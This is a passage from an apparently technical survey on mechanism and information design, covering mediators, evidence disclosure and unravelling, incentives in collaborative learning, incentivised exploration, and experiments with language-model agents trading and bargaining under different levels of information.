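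*Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2022) studies mediators that give private advice throughout a game. An extensive-form game is a tree of possible moves and chance events, in which players may not know exactly where they are. Before each move, the player reports what it has observed, and the mediator recommends one action. Because the advice arrives gradually, a player has less information to exploit than under ReMBo, which announces complete policies at the start.

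However, the player can now lie or disobey at every step. The mediator remembers all messages and stops advising a player whose report doesn't fit that player's earlier reports and recommended actions. An equilibrium only has to withstand deviations by one player at a time, so Zhang and Sandholm can leave out every case in which several players deviate. This keeps the problem small enough for linear programming to find the best mediator in time polynomial in the size of the game tree.

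If the mediator remembers only its exchange with the current player, it can't pass information between players, and finding the best advice becomes NP-hard in general.

Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Equilibria and Mechanisms via Learning in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games*, replace the linear program with learning. They set up a game between the mediator and a deviator, which looks for each player's most profitable deviation. The mediator maximises its own objective, such as the players' total reward, minus $\lambda$ times the sum of the players' gains from deviating. This closely resembles ReMBo's objective, but here Zhang and colleagues prove that when $\lambda$ is above some finite critical value, the solution is exactly the best mediator with no profitable deviations. The proof relies on random recommendations, which make the problem linear in the mediator's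 strategy, a property that ReMBo's deterministic policies lack.

The critical $\lambda$ can be very large, which makes rewards vary too widely for deep reinforcement learning to estimate them precisely. Zhang and colleagues instead set a target $\tau$ for the mediator's objective. The deviator then chooses between exposing a shortfall from the target and exploiting a profitable deviation, and all rewards stay between −2 and 2. The algorithm raises the target if the mediator can meet it without leaving a profitable deviation, and lowers it otherwise.

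They tested the version with a fixed $\lambda$ on 23 small and medium-sized games, storing the strategies in tables. It was often more than ten times faster than linear programming. In one ridesharing game with 6,238 nodes, it found a nearly optimal mediator in 4 seconds, while linear programming took almost 9 minutes. The comparison somewhat favours learning, since its reported time is the best over several settings. On some larger games, neither method finished within an hour when players could lie to the mediator. When they used deep learning instead of tables, the version with a target solved a four-round auction in which the mediator also set payments, but the fixed-$\lambda$ version failed.

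### Learning what the agents want

All these planners can evaluate how much each agent would gain by deviating, or at least observe its rewards in training. A real app may record only whether drivers take the suggested route. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (Alanqary, Baba and colleagues, 2026) studies what a planner can learn from such responses. If agents make mistakes but choose better actions more often, as in the quantal response model, the planner can quickly learn their utilities up to a shift and a positive rescaling. If agents always choose their best action, their responses reveal less, because a strong preference looks the same as a weak one.

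Utilities learned in this way are enough to predict which advice an agent will follow. They don't provide a common scale for adding up different agents' rewards, so a planner needs other information to maximise the total.

In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026), the mediator adds small payments while it learns the agents' utilities and steers the agents towards its preferred equilibrium. The average payment per round shrinks at least as fast as $T^{-1/8}$ over $T$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors. At that rate, halving it takes about 256 times as many rounds. The guarantee holds only if each agent learns separately, and well enough, in every situation the mediator marks as distinct.

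## Partners who can withhold evidence of their quality

Unlike a driver, who can name any destination, a hospital that claims to have good data may be able to prove it. Such evidence rules out some lies, which is sometimes enough to make all types public without payments. If agents can't prove their quality, those with the most to offer may leave the group instead. Economists use the term "unravelling" for both the disclosure and the departures, which can be confusing.

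### Two kinds of unravelling

Suppose a partner's quality is 1, 2 or 3, with equal probability, and only the partner knows which. The others pay it an amount equal to the quality they expect, and it can either prove its quality or stay silent. If partners of every quality stayed silent, each would get the average, 2, so a partner of quality 3 proves it and gets 3. A silent partner must then have quality 1 or 2, which averages 1.5, so a partner of quality 2 proves it too. The others can then infer that a silent partner has quality 1.

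Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller of boxed apples who may withhold the exact number in a box but may not lie about it. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. Buyers assume the worst quality that fits the label, so the seller does best by stating the exact number.

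Now suppose partners can't prove their quality. Each could earn 0.9 times its quality alone, while the pool pays every member the average quality of its members. With all three types in the pool, the average is 2. Type 3 could earn 2.7 alone, so it leaves. The average falls to 1.5, and type 2 leaves because it could earn 1.8 alone, so only type 1 remains. Average earnings across the three types fall from 2 to about 1.83, because types 2 and 3 lose the benefit of working together.

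George Akerlof described this second process in 1970, using the market for second-hand cars. How many types leave depends on what partners can earn alone. If they can earn 0.7 times their quality, type 3 leaves but type 2 stays, and if they can earn only 0.6 times their quality, nobody leaves.

### Training a model together

Capitaine, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Unravelling in Collaborative Learning*, ask whether the second process can destroy a machine learning collaboration. Their agents all want a model that makes few errors on the same target population, but each draws samples from its own source, which may have poor sensors, for example. Agent $j$'s type is the bias of its source,

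$$\theta_j = \sup_g |R_j(g) - R_0(g)|,$$

where $R_j(g)$ and $R_0(g)$ are the average losses of model $g$ on the agent's source and on the target. A low type therefore means good data.

An agent that trains on $n$ samples can be confident that its model's loss exceeds the best possible by at most

$$\varepsilon(\theta, n) = 2\Big[\frac{\alpha}{(1+n)^\rho} + \beta + \theta\Big].$$

More samples shrink the first term but not the bias. The constant $\beta$ depends on how flexible the models are. For a pool, the same formula applies with $N$ total samples and the average bias $\bar\theta$, weighted by how many samples each agent gives. Each agent loses $c$ per sample it draws and $a$ per unit of $\varepsilon$. Working alone, all agents would draw the same number of samples, $n_0$, because bias doesn't change the value of an extra sample.

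A benevolent aggregator runs the pool and can't pay anyone. If it knew the types, it would do best to admit everyone but take samples only from the agents with the best data. Each sample helps all the members, so the pool needs fewer samples than the agents would draw separately. In a slightly simplified version of the rule, $J$ agents that would each draw $n_0$ samples alone need $(1+n_0)J^{1/(1+\rho)} - 1$ in total. With $\rho = \tfrac12$ and $n_0 = 99$, eight agents need 399 samples instead of 792.

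The rule asks each contributor for the most it would give before preferring to leave:

$$n_j = n_0 + \frac{a}{c}\big[\varepsilon(\theta_j, n_0) - \varepsilon(\bar\theta, N)\big].$$

Among the contributors, those with better data give fewer samples, because they gain less from the pool.

If the aggregator simply asks for the types, this feature rewards exaggeration. Suppose there are ten contributors and a bias of 0.1 percentage points is worth ten samples. An agent that claims a bias 0.1 points lower than its true one gives nine fewer samples, and each of the other nine must give one more.

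Let $x_j$ be the amount by which agent $j$ understates its bias, and $\bar x$ the weighted average of these amounts among contributors. Substituting the claimed types into the rule shows that agent $j$'s gain from joining is

$$2a(x_j - \bar x).$$

A contributor therefore gains only if it exaggerates more than average, which they can't all do. Suppose three contributors with biases of 1, 2 and 3 per cent all claim 1 per cent, the lowest bias possible. The contributor with the best data can't exaggerate, so it loses by taking part and leaves. The next-best contributor then exaggerates less than the one that remains, so it loses and leaves too.

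Capitaine and colleagues prove that in every pure-strategy equilibrium, either nobody joins the pool or only the agent with the worst data does. The result concerns this rule, so it doesn't show that every rule without payments fails.

### Testing the data instead of asking

VCG payments would restore truthful reporting, but Capitaine and colleagues show that this would require paying some agents. Without payments, the aggregator can influence agents only by making them worse off, for instance by giving them a less accurate model.

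Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025), in *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, do allow payments. In their model, each agent wants to reach a certain accuracy as cheaply as possible, and the value of a sample depends on who supplies it. They show that reimbursing each agent's sampling costs makes their mechanism strategy-proof, and that no other payment based on contributions does so. But payments can also discourage agents from taking part. In *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (2026), an agent whose data harm the others' models pays for the damage, and may do better by training alone.

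The solution of Capitaine and colleagues is to test the data:

1. Each agent says only whether it wants to join. Those that join hand over $q$ samples.
2. The aggregator estimates each agent's bias by comparing these samples with some that it holds from the target population.
3. It applies the contribution rule to the estimates, with a safety margin. When it decides how much to ask of an agent, it assumes that the agent's data are better than estimated and everyone else's are worse. Both changes lower the request, so an estimation error is unlikely to drive the agent away.
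4. It requests any further samples, trains the model and gives it to all members.

For yes-or-no classification, the aggregator can carry out the second step by flipping the labels of the agent's samples, adding the target samples and training a classifier on the mixture. If the two sources agree, a classifier that does well on the target samples must do badly on the flipped ones, so a classifier that does well on both shows that the sources differ. The estimated bias is 1 minus the lowest achievable sum of the error rates on the target and flipped samples.

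Capitaine and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, no agent gains by staying out if everyone else joins. Agents don't need to know their own types. The proof assumes that all agents care about the same target, make the same trade-off between accuracy and sampling costs, and submit random samples from their sources. It covers only one agent leaving at a time, so a group might still gain by forming its own pool. Everyone staying out is also an equilibrium, because an agent gains nothing by joining a pool with no other members.

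The test must also be small enough not to deter anyone, which requires

$$q \le n_0 - \frac{2a}{c}(\theta_{\max} - \theta_{\min}).$$

This condition is more restrictive than it looks. For example, setting $n_0 = 99$, $\alpha = 1$ and $\rho = \tfrac12$ gives $2a/c = 2{,}000$. If the biases span 4 percentage points, the test can use at most 19 samples. The paper's bound on the estimation error is then above 22 percentage points, so it doesn't guarantee that the aggregator can tell the best data from the worst. The same problem arises for any parameters with $\rho \le 1$. Real estimates may be far more accurate than this worst-case bound, but a safety margin based on it could cancel most of the requested samples. The theorem therefore ensures participation but doesn't guarantee that the pool's model is close to the best one.

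### Why agents withhold proof

Agents may keep quiet even when they have perfect evidence, most simply because disclosing it is costly. Suppose proof costs 0.7 in the example with qualities 1, 2 and 3. Type 3 still gains by disclosing, since $3 - 0.7 = 2.3$ is more than 2. Type 2 would get only 1.3 by disclosing, so it can stay silent with type 1 and get 1.5.

Another reason is that the others may not know whether an agent has evidence. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) derives full disclosure for a buyer who can detect that a seller is withholding something. Suppose instead that each partner has proof only half the time, whatever its type. Types 2 and 3 disclose when they can, but a silent partner may have no proof. The average quality of silent partners is 1.75, so type 1 benefits from hiding its evidence, while a type 3 without proof loses 1.25.

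Finally, the others may use the information against the agent that discloses it. The able agent in the ten-task example would refuse to prove its ability even if the proof were free, because its partner would then give it all the work. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies agents in a similar position, whose partners, if fully informed, would leave them no better off than if they walked away. Such agents can do well by disclosing selectively, but in some equilibria they do worse than if they had no evidence, perhaps because the others treat silence as suspicious.

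### Disclosing only to a committed partner

An agent that fears exploitation could disclose its type only to partners that have committed not to exploit it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) develops this idea for computer programs that can read one another's code.

Their main example is a dispute between two countries over territory. An earlier version of the paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), analyses it further. Suppose, for illustration, that the territory is worth 1 and war costs each side 0.1. Country 2 is equally likely to be strong, and win a war with probability 0.6, or weak, and win with probability 0.2. Country 1 does best by offering a share of 0.1, which only a weak country 2 accepts. A strong one fights, and on average it gets $0.6 - 0.1 = 0.5$ from the war and country 1 gets 0.3.

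A strong country 2 could let inspectors in to prove its strength, and country 1 would then offer it 0.5. But the inspectors would also find a weak point, which country 1 would attack. So country 2 keeps them out, and the war goes ahead. If country 2 could prove its strength without exposing the weak point, ordinary unravelling would prevent the war.

Conditional disclosure also prevents war. Country 2 admits the inspectors only if country 1 has committed to offer it 0.6 if it proves to be strong, and not to exploit the weak point. Both sides then get 0.1 more than they would from war. A weak country would want this offer too, but it can't prove that it is strong. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI systems could face the same problem if they can only prove something by sharing source code or a whole neural network.

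In the general version, every agent submits a program that decides what to disclose and how to act after seeing the other agents' programs. If all the programs are the agreed ones, they disclose their types to one another and carry out the agreed joint policy. If agent $j$ submits a different program, the others still share their types among themselves, but they tell $j$ nothing and punish it. Agent $j$ has no reason to deviate if its agreed payoff $x_j$ satisfies, for each of its types,

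$$x_j(\theta_j) \ge \max_{a_j} \mathbb{E}\big[u_j\big(\theta, (a_j, \tau_{-j}(\theta_{-j}))\big) \mid \theta_j\big],$$

where $\tau_{-j}$ is the harshest punishment the others can choose.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that an outcome is possible in equilibrium exactly when it is feasible and meets this condition. The outcome doesn't have to be incentive compatible, because the programs disclose true types and leave no reports to falsify. In Myerson's trading example, honest reporting made some worthwhile sales fail, but traders who could prove their values this way could complete them all. The theorem also permits many other outcomes, including poor ones, so the agents still have to agree on one.

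If programs had to match exactly, a trivial difference in code would trigger punishment. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore construct a program that simulates the others and cooperates if they disclose and cooperate. Two such programs could simulate each other forever, so at each level of simulation a program has a small probability $\epsilon$ of cooperating without checking. Shared random numbers make all copies do this together, which ensures that the simulation ends.

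The drawback is that an agent may gain slightly by deviating. If the highest possible payoff is $u$, this gain is at most $u\big((1-\epsilon)^{-2} - 1\big)$, or about 2 per cent of $u$ when $\epsilon = 0.01$.

The practical obstacles are larger. An agent must show that the code it has shared is the code it actually runs, and sharing the code may reveal the agent's type. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest placing copies of the agents in a sealed environment, where they can inspect each other but can send out only what their programs have agreed to disclose. In 2023 they considered this degree of transparency and commitment beyond what existing AI systems and human institutions could achieve.

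### What evidence changes in the revelation principle

The revelation principle assumes that every type can send every other type's message, but evidence can make this impossible. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, first worked out when the principle still holds.

Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2021), in *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification*, give an example in which the revelation principle fails. Applicants have type 1, 2 or 3, and each can pass only for the next type up. The planner wants to accept types 2 and 3. If it accepts everyone who reports 2 or 3, type 1 gets in by claiming to be type 2. If it accepts only those who report 3, type 2 gets in by claiming to be type 3, and type 1 is kept out because it can't make that claim. The planner can therefore accept the right applicants only by using a rule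 under which type 2 lies.

This can't happen if the relation "can pass for" is transitive, meaning that if type A can pass for type B, and B can pass for type C, then A can pass for C. Evidence that agents can hide but not forge has this property. If A can pass for B by hiding one certificate, and B can pass for C by hiding another, then A can pass for C by hiding both.

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, prove a revelation principle for agents that report and then act, as in the merge example. Let $C(\theta)$ be the set of types that type $\theta$ can claim to be, always including itself. Let $U(\hat\theta, d; \theta)$ be the average payoff, including any reward from the planner, of an agent of type $\theta$ that reports $\hat\theta$ and then acts by rule $d$. Honesty and obedience must satisfy

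$$U(\theta, \text{obey}; \theta) \ge U(\hat\theta, d; \theta)$$

for every report $\hat\theta$ in $C(\theta)$ and every rule $d$ that type $\theta$ can carry out. The recommended actions must also be possible for the reported type. Bergemann and colleagues prove that these direct mechanisms can produce exactly the same outcomes as all mechanisms with one round of messages before the agent acts. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* extends the principle with partial verification to repeated interaction.

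The standard proof still works, because a type that can claim to be $\hat\theta$ could also have sent $\hat\theta$'s message in the original mechanism. The converse, that every direct mechanism counts as an ordinary one, requires transitivity.

The planner now has fewer lies to deter. If ten types are strictly ordered and each can pass only for those below it, 45 false reports are possible instead of 90. But an agent that hides an ability still has it when it acts, so the planner must prevent double deviations, in which the agent denies having an ability and then uses it.

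Whether evidence helps depends on which lie an agent wants to tell. In the A-or-B example, only the low type wanted to lie, so proof of a high value was enough. In the ten-task example, an able agent wants to claim that it is unable, and a certificate of ability can't rule that out because the agent can withhold it.

Partners in a data pool can overstate or understate the quality of their data. A test can stop a partner with poor data from passing it off as good. But a partner with good data could submit its worst samples to the test, be taken for a poor source, contribute nothing further and still receive the model. Capitaine and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the test samples are random, so their mechanism needs some way to check how partners choose those samples.

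## A planner that chooses what each agent learns

The partners in the previous section decided whether to prove their own quality. Here the planner holds the information, usually because it has seen what many agents did and what resulted. It can't pay the agents or act for them, but it chooses how much to tell each one. Economists call this information design. With a single agent, it is called Bayesian persuasion, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011. The planner announces a rule for choosing messages, observes the facts and sends a message. The agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule and does what is best for itself.

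### Testing the less promising option

Suppose agents arrive one after another and each chooses once between the same two options, like diners choosing a restaurant. If one agent tries the less promising option and it turns out to be better, all later agents benefit, but the agent who tries it takes the risk. *Exploration and Persuasion* (Slivkins, 2024) calls the planner's task incentivised exploration. In its model, each agent knows its place in the queue but learns about earlier choices and results only from the planner's message.

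For example, suppose each option has a fixed but unknown reward. Option 1's reward is 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, and option 2's is 2 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise. The average rewards are 0.6 and 0.5, so agent 1 takes option 1, and the planner sees the result.

If the planner discloses everything and option 1 paid 1, agent 2 chooses option 1 because a certain 1 is better than an average of 0.5. Every later agent does the same. Agents therefore test option 2 only when option 1 paid 0, which happens 40 per cent of the time. Their long-run average payoff is $0.6 \cdot 1 + 0.4 \cdot 0.25 \cdot 2 = 0.8$. If they knew both payoffs, they would average $0.25 \cdot 2 + 0.75 \cdot 0.6 = 0.95$.

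Now suppose the planner only makes recommendations. It recommends option 2 to agent 2 whenever option 1 paid 0, and with probability $x$ when option 1 paid 1. If agent 2 gets this recommendation, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{option 1 pays 1} \mid \text{option 2 recommended}) = \frac{0.6x}{0.4 + 0.6x}.$$

This is also agent 2's expected payoff from option 1. The planner knows nothing about option 2 yet, so its expected payoff is still 0.5. Agent 2 therefore obeys a recommendation to test option 2 if the fraction is at most 0.5, which means $0.6x \le 0.4$, or $x \le 2/3$. With $x = 2/3$, agent 2 tests option 2 with probability $0.4 + 0.6 \cdot \tfrac23 = 0.8$. Agent 2 is then indifferent between the options, so a cautious planner would choose a slightly lower $x$. If the planner recommends option 1, agent 2 can infer that option 1 paid 1, so it obeys that recommendation too.

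Agent 3 can complete the testing. The method in *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (2015) hides one round of exploration among many rounds in which the planner recommends the option it believes is best. Here, the planner recommends option 2 to agent 3 either because the test showed that it pays 2 or because nobody has tested it. Each case has probability 0.2, and agent 3 can't tell them apart. Across both cases, option 2 pays 1.25 on average and option 1 pays 0.75, so agent 3 follows the recommendation. From agent 4 on, everyone gets the better option.

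Agent 2 does worse than under full disclosure, averaging 0.6, which it could have had without the planner, instead of 0.8. Agent 3 averages 0.8 either way, and each later agent gains 0.15, so the group as a whole benefits once there are at least five agents.

This works only if agents can't see one another's choices. If they can, agent 3 sees that agent 2 took option 1, infers that option 1 paid 1, and refuses to test option 2. In general, when choices are visible, the first agent to test option 2 knows that no one has tested it before. It obeys only if, given the recommendation to test option 2, option 1 is at least as likely to have paid 0 as 1. Since option 1 pays 0 only 40 per cent of the time, no scheme can then get option 2 tested more than 80 per cent of the time.

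Some options can't be tested this way. If option 1 yielded 0.7 in its bad case instead of 0, every agent would expect at least 0.7 from it, and no message about option 1 would make option 2 attractive.

### Private types and many options

A single recommendation may not suit agents with different private types. A planner that doesn't know where drivers are going can still tell them all which roads it believes are clear, and each driver can then choose a route. Kalvit, Slivkins and Gur (2024), in *Incentivized Exploration via Filtered Posterior Sampling*, build a general method on this idea. An agent's type lists the features $x_i$ that each option $i$ has for that agent. The average reward is $x_i \cdot u$, where the list of weights $u$, called the model, is the same for everyone and unknown. The method works as follows:

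1. The planner starts with warm-up data on the options, which it may have paid agents to collect.
2. In each round, it uses all its data to compute a probability distribution over models and draws one model from it at random.
3. It converts this model into a message by a fixed rule that everyone knows. The message could be a ranking of the options.
4. The agent uses its type to work out which option the message recommends to it, such as the highest-ranked option available to it.

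If the message only names the best option, this is Thompson sampling, a standard learning method that picks each option with the probability that it is the best, given the data so far.

The example shows why the method needs warm-up data. After agent 1 chooses, the planner draws a model, and in a quarter of draws option 2 yields 2. If option 1 yielded 1, the planner therefore recommends option 2 with probability 0.25. If option 1 yielded 0, the two options tie in the other three quarters of draws. If the planner breaks ties in favour of option 2, agent 2 follows the recommendation, because 0.25 is below the limit of 2/3. But if it breaks ties in favour of option 1, it recommends option 2 with probability 0.25 whatever option 1 yielded, so the recommendation carries no information and agent 2 ignores it.

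Kalvit and colleagues' guarantee depends on how clearly a message identifies the best option. Let $\alpha$ be the smallest advantage of the recommended option over any alternative, for any type and any model that leads to the same message. Let $\delta$ be the prior probability of the rarest message, and let $\lambda$ measure how much warm-up data the planner has on the combination of features it knows least about. If

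$$\lambda \ge C\,\frac{D}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{2}{\delta},$$

where $C$ is a constant and $D$ depends mainly on the noise in the rewards, then every agent expects at least $\alpha - \varepsilon/2$ more from obeying than from any other option. The reason is that, given the data, the drawn model has the same distribution as the true one. With enough data the two are close, so the message is nearly always the one that the true model would have produced.

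With private types, a clear message may not exist. If two options are almost equally good for some type, a small change in the model reverses their order, and $\alpha$ may be zero or negative. The planner can then guarantee only that an agent gains very little by disobeying.

Rankings work well when agents differ only in which options are open to them. Suppose there are $K$ options whose average rewards are independent and equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Each of the $K!$ rankings then has the same probability, and the average rewards of options next to each other in the ranking differ by $1/(K+1)$ on average. The planner needs on the order of $K^3 \log K$ warm-up samples of each option, or about 2,300 for ten options, ignoring constants.

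Kalvit and colleagues describe the necessary amount of warm-up data as independent of the number of rounds, but their bound grows with the logarithm of that number if earlier results influenced which data the planner collected. The planner also needs the agents' types for the warm-up records. *Bayesian Exploration with Heterogeneous Agents* (2019) suggests asking for them in a survey after agents have received their recommendations. Collecting the data can also be slow. *Geometry Meets Incentives* (2025) shows how to do it through recommendations alone when the options form a $d$-dimensional ball, using a number of samples that grows only polynomially with $d$. For other sets of options, the number can grow exponentially.

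The guarantee relies only on the warm-up data, so it holds even if earlier agents ignored their messages. But it assumes that an agent's reward doesn't depend on what other agents do.

### Public and private messages

When agents affect one another, it matters who sees each message. *Bayesian Persuasion with Externalities* (Shaki, Gan and Kraus, 2025) compares three arrangements. Under public persuasion, everyone sees every message, and under private persuasion, each agent sees only its own. Under semi-private persuasion, everyone sees all the recommended actions, but the planner may give each agent further information in private. The semi-private case arises naturally when agents can see one another's actions.

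In one of their examples, two agents each choose left or right. Each gets 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. The planner gets 1 if both choose left and 0 otherwise. If it publicly recommends left to both, each would rather switch to right, so the planner gets 0 from public messages.

With private messages, the planner can recommend left to both agents with probability 1/4 and different actions otherwise, with each agent equally likely to be the one sent right. An agent told to go left then believes with probability $\tfrac{3/8}{3/8 + 1/4} = 0.6$ that the other is going right, so it obeys. The planner earns 1/4 on average. It could earn 1/3 by recommending left to both with probability 1/3, which would make an agent told to go left indifferent. The agents lose as the planner gains, with their own average falling from 1 to 2/3.

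A planner with private channels can always send everyone the same message, so it never does worse than with public ones. Revealing more information can still help it. In another of Shaki and colleagues' examples, two agents can deviate together. Obeying gives each a modest payoff. If they deviate, one gets 10 and the other gets 0, and a hidden fact determines which. If neither knows this fact, each expects 5 from deviating, so both agree to it. If the planner reveals the fact, the agent that would get 0 refuses, and both obey.

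Shaki and colleagues group the agents into categories that the planner knows, such as drivers with the same origin and destination. They can compute the best rule for any of the three arrangements in polynomial time if the number of categories, the number of actions, and the limit on how many agents can deviate together are all fixed. If that limit can grow with the problem, finding the best rule is NP-hard.

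### Markets of language models

Extra information can't hurt a perfectly rational agent acting alone, because the agent can ignore it, but in a group it can change how the others behave. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten language models: GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.7. In most experiments, copies of the same model played all the roles, and the prompts told each copy to maximise its own gain.

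The models played three games. In the trading game, two agents exchanged units of two resources using up to eight messages, in 90 different markets. In the bargaining game, a buyer and a seller negotiated one price over two, four or six messages, with 15 pairs of values and costs. In the auction, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one sealed price, in 30 markets. A matched pair traded only if the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's asking price.

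Each game had three levels of disclosure. At the lowest level, agents knew only their own values or costs. At the coarse level, they also learned, depending on the game, how the other trader ranked the resources, whether a profitable price existed, or how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranked. At the full level, they saw the exact numbers. The table gives some results. For bargaining, the score is 1 for an equal split of the gains, 0.19 for a 95-to-5 split and 0 for no deal.

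| Game | Model | Coarse | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade (% of possible gains) | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7 | 90.8 |
| | GPT-5.1 | 97.2 | 88.4 |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1 | 85.6 |
| | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9 | 79.0 |
| Auction (% of possible gains) | GPT-5.1 | 98.9 | 91.0 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97 | 78 |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6 | 64.1 |
| | Grok 4.7 | 97.4 | 62.1 |
| Bargaining (six messages) | GPT-6 Sol | 0.71 | 0.83 |
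| | GPT-5.1 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| | Grok 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.17 |

Full disclosure was most consistently harmful in the auction, where it lowered total gains for nine of the ten models. The submitted prices still matched the right buyers and sellers, and those pairs could have achieved over 99 per cent of the possible gains. But sellers asked for more and most buyers offered less. If an item is worth 80 to the buyer and costs the seller 30, a seller that knows the buyer's value may ask for 70 while a buyer that knows the seller's cost bids 40, and they lose a trade worth 50.

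In the trading game, exact numbers helped agents find good trades but also let them see how much they could demand. GPT-6 Sol already found nearly all the gains with coarse information. In the markets that gave the second agent more room to exploit the first, full disclosure raised the second agent's share of the possible gains by 11.1 percentage points and lowered the first agent's by 22.5. Claude Sonnet 5 had been missing good trades, and both of its copies did better with exact numbers. With ten resources instead of two, good trades were harder to find, and full disclosure beat coarse disclosure for nine models but made almost no difference for GPT-6 Sol.

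In bargaining, full disclosure raised Grok 4.7's agreement rate from 80 to 100 per cent, but the agreements became very lopsided. Pairs of different models showed similar patterns. In the auction, all six pairings that Erdogan and colleagues tried did 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points worse under full disclosure.

They also tested a mediator, another copy of the model that proposed a trade to maximise the total gain. Each agent could privately accept or reject the proposal. For the four models tested, the mediator came close to the maximum when it had the exact values, while agents negotiating directly did better with coarse information than with full information. The best arrangement may therefore be to give the details to a mediator and keep them from the negotiators. But the mediator also differed from the negotiators in its goal and procedure, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect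 of who gets the information.

The experimenters supplied all the values truthfully. A real mediator would have to get them from the agents, which would have reasons to lie. The models also ran at low reasoning effort. The error bars reflect differences between markets, not how much a model's answers vary across repeated runs of the same market.

### Commitment and shared beliefs

Incentivised exploration requires the planner to keep to its announced rule. In the example with two options, suppose option 1 yielded 1. Testing option 2 then lowers agent 2's reward by an average of 0.5 and raises each later agent's by 0.25. A planner that expects at least three more agents would therefore prefer to recommend option 2 every time instead of two thirds of the time. If agent 2 expects this, the recommendation gives it no information and it takes option 1. An agent that sees a single recommendation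 can't check how often the planner makes it, so the promise needs some other support to be credible, such as an outside audit of the software.

The planner also has to know what the agents believe. Suppose agent 2 thinks that option 1 pays 1 with probability 0.7 instead of 0.6. The condition for obedience becomes $0.7x \le 0.3$, so $x$ can be at most $3/7$, and agent 2 would ignore a planner that used $2/3$. A lower $x$ allows for such differences in belief but results in fewer tests.

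Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration*, show that the planner doesn't need to know the agents' beliefs if the agents are unsure of their place in the queue. Suppose the planner always has agent 2 test option 2, and afterwards recommends option 2 only if it paid 2. An agent knows only that it is equally likely to be agent 2, 3 or 4, and believes that option 1 pays 1 with probability $p$. If it is agent 2, obeying a recommendation of option 2 costs it $p - 0.5$ on average. If it is agent 3 or 4, it gets this recommendation with probability 0.25 and gains $2 - p$ by obeying. Obeying is better overall if

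$$2 \cdot 0.25\,(2 - p) \ge p - 0.5,$$

which holds for every $p$ up to 1.

The general result uses learning algorithms with low swap regret, meaning that over all the rounds in which the planner recommended a given option, switching to any other single option would have gained little on average. An agent that doesn't know which of these rounds it is in faces roughly this average, so obeying is close to optimal whatever its prior. In a queue of $T$ agents, each must be unsure of its place by somewhat more than $\sqrt{T}$ positions. The agents' beliefs can conflict, but each agent must give every option a reasonable chance of being the best and expect average rewards to change only slowly.

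Agents may also have information that the planner lacks. For example, if agent 2 hears from agent 1 that option 1 gave a reward of 1, it won't test option 2. *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (2026) argues that a common prior is not enough to predict behaviour in such cases, and proposes that the planner assume only that agents avoid clearly unreasonable actions.

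### Deception and trust

Whether selective disclosure is deceptive depends partly on what agents think a recommendation means. In the example, an agent that knows the planner's rule draws correct conclusions from the recommendation, but an agent that takes "try option 2" to mean "option 2 is probably best for you" is misled. Even an agent that understands the rule may object to giving up 0.2 on average to benefit strangers.

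A planner can rely less on agents' trust if it shows them actual results. *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2018) lets each agent see the choices and rewards of some earlier agents. The planner picks these agents in advance, so it can't select results to suit its purpose. At first, agents are in separate groups, and each group sees only its own results. When rewards are noisy, some groups have bad luck with the more promising option and try the other one. Later agents see results from many groups. In the long run, regret grows at the best possible rate. However, the method relies on noise, so in the example, where each option always gives the same reward, it would get option 2 tested only 40 per cent of the time, as under full disclosure.

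A planner that sends only honest messages can still harm agents if its goals differ from theirs. Arghal and colleagues study a planner that can't lie and knows no more than the public, but controls how accurate each agent's private signal is. Suppose the public belief that a restaurant is good is 0.65 and signals are right 70 per cent of the time. The next diner follows the signal and goes to the restaurant with probability 0.56. If a planner paid by the restaurant lowers the accuracy to 60 per cent, the diner ignores the signal, as agents in a herd do, and always goes. The diner's chance of choosing correctly falls from 70 to 65 per cent, even though the diner knows exactly how accurate the signal is. The choice also reveals nothing to the next diner, so the planner can repeat this indefinitely.

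## Language model teams with separate facts: free and costly sharing

In many teams of language models, each agent holds some of the facts and chooses whether to share them, with no planner deciding who learns what. If the agents all pursue one shared goal, they are playing a common-payoff game, and in theory they have no reason to withhold anything. Two experiments from 2026 tested whether language models do share their facts. Helping a teammate reduced the helper's own reward in the second experiment but not in the first.

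### Ten copies and a hundred facts

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) simulates a company staffed by ten agents, all copies of one model. The agents start with different shares of 100 facts, such as sales figures and budgets. Each agent always has two open tasks, and each task requires four randomly chosen facts. An agent that submits a task earns $10,000 and gets a new task.

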